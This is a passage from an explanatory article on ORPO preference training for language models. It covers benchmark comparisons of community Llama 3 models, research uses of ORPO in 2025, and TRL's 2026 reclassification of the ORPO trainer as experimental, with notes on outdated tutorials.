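The full-epoch model beat Meta's Instruct model by less than a point on both GPT4All and TruthfulQA. The pretrained model was already ahead of Instruct on GPT4All, so that win is weak evidence for ORPO. TruthfulQA accounted for two thirds of ORPO's gain in average score over the pretrained model. The improvement on TruthfulQA may come more from the data than from the method, because the dataset includes about a thousand pairs written to reward truthful answers.

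It isn't possible to tell from these scores how much ORPO itself contributed. Meta trained its Instruct model on different data and with a far larger budget, so the comparison with it mixes the effects of method, data and scale. The comparison with the pretrained model shows that this training helped, but plain SFT on the same chosen answers might have helped as much, since at λ = 0.1 most of ORPO's loss is the SFT term. To separate the effects, someone would have to train the same pretrained model on the same 40,000 pairs with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The tests also mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are a poor guide to whether people would like the model's answers, which is what preference training is meant to improve.

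A second community model has the same problem, and its ranking against Llama 3 8B Instruct depends on which tests are included. dfurman reports training *Llama-3-8B-Orpo-v0.1* with ORPO on 4,000 pairs from Labonne's dataset. On the six tasks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the model averaged 64.67, between pretrained Llama 3 8B at 62.35 and Instruct at 66.87. The whole deficit to Instruct comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which the ORPO model scored 48.75 and Instruct 68.69. On the other five tasks, the ORPO model averaged 67.86 and Instruct 66.51. The ORPO model improved only slightly on the pretrained model's GSM8K score of 45.34, which isn't surprising after training on 4,000 mostly general-purpose pairs.

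On a newer, harder version of the leaderboard, dfurman's model scored 30% on IFEval's strict check of whether answers follow instructions. Mistral-ORPO-α, trained on about fifteen times as many pairs, had scored 50.1% on a strict check of whole prompts in tests by Hong and colleagues. The base models and test setups differ, but the gap suggests that a few thousand pairs are too few to turn a pretrained model into a reliable assistant.

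### Research uses in 2025

In 2025, several narrower projects used ORPO to teach a small model from a stronger one. In one of them, ORPO-Distill, Singh and colleagues used a strong penalty to teach small models to reason.

Another is *Cmprsr* (2025), which trains a model to shorten long prompts before another model reads them. For each chunk of text from MeetingBank, a collection of meeting transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini writes the chosen compression and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano writes the rejected one. The pair stays in the dataset only if the chosen version is closer to the original on BERT-F1, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The developers ran both ORPO and DPO from the base model and from an SFT model, the kind of design Labonne's comparison lacked.

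*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports on ORPO with small OPT models. It is part of BabyLM research, which studies models that learn from roughly as much text as a child encounters. The researchers also considered contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that came from machine translation. One of their measures was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It was 0.60 for one ORPO model and 0.47 for another, so the variety of the output depends on more than the choice of loss.

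In ORPO-Distill and *Cmprsr*, a stronger model wrote the chosen answers. This suits ORPO, which works best when the chosen answers are worth copying. The method may appeal less to developers of leading models, who have no stronger model to copy.

### Software support in 2026

On 31 March 2026 Hugging Face released version 1.0 of its TRL library, which separates stable trainers from experimental ones. The announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), uses the ORPO trainer as its example of an experimental one. The stable trainers cover SFT, DPO, reward models and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. Hugging Face's *Experimental* page warns that anything in the experimental part may change or disappear in any release without notice, and advises against relying on it in production.

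Hugging Face gives no specific reason for marking its ORPO trainer as experimental. It generally weighs the work of maintaining a trainer against how many people use it, so the label suggests that ORPO has had too few users to justify the upkeep, not that the method works poorly. The June 2026 *TRL* documentation also marks the trainer for PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF, as experimental.

KTO, which learns from single rated answers, was also experimental in June, but Hugging Face had named it as a candidate for promotion. By August, in version 1.11.0, users could import the KTO trainer from the main package. Hugging Face's *TRL* package page now lists it with the trainers for SFT, DPO and GRPO, while ORPO does not appear on the page.

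Old ORPO tutorials therefore need small changes. Labonne's code imports the trainer from the main package, but current code must import it from `trl.experimental.orpo`. The tokenizer argument also has a new name.

LLaMA-Factory, Axolotl and Unsloth all rely on TRL for ORPO, so a change to TRL's trainer can break ORPO in all three. According to Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries, OpenRLHF and torchtune support DPO but not ORPO. The JAX library EasyDeL has its own ORPO trainer, described in *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) Trainer*.

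AWS has archived its ORPO tutorial for Trainium, Amazon's own training chip, because it ended support for NxD Training, the library the tutorial relied on, and for the older PyTorch training software beneath it. The archived page also taught DPO, so the change was not specific to ORPO.

People who still use the AWS page should be careful with its settings. It describes ORPO's beta as though it were DPO's β, which works in the opposite direction. Its example also uses a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly nineteen times the rate Hong and colleagues used.

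Tutorials often give up ORPO's main saving by starting from a model that has already been through SFT. AWS recommends this, and Hugging Face's example trains Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. TRL's default learning rate for ORPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶, also suits such a model better than a pretrained one. Hugging Face says the example takes about 30 minutes on eight GPUs, but gives no time for DPO on the same task. By the compute figures above, one epoch of DPO from the same starting model would take a third more compute than one of ORPO. If DPO stored the reference model's results, further epochs would take the same compute for both methods.
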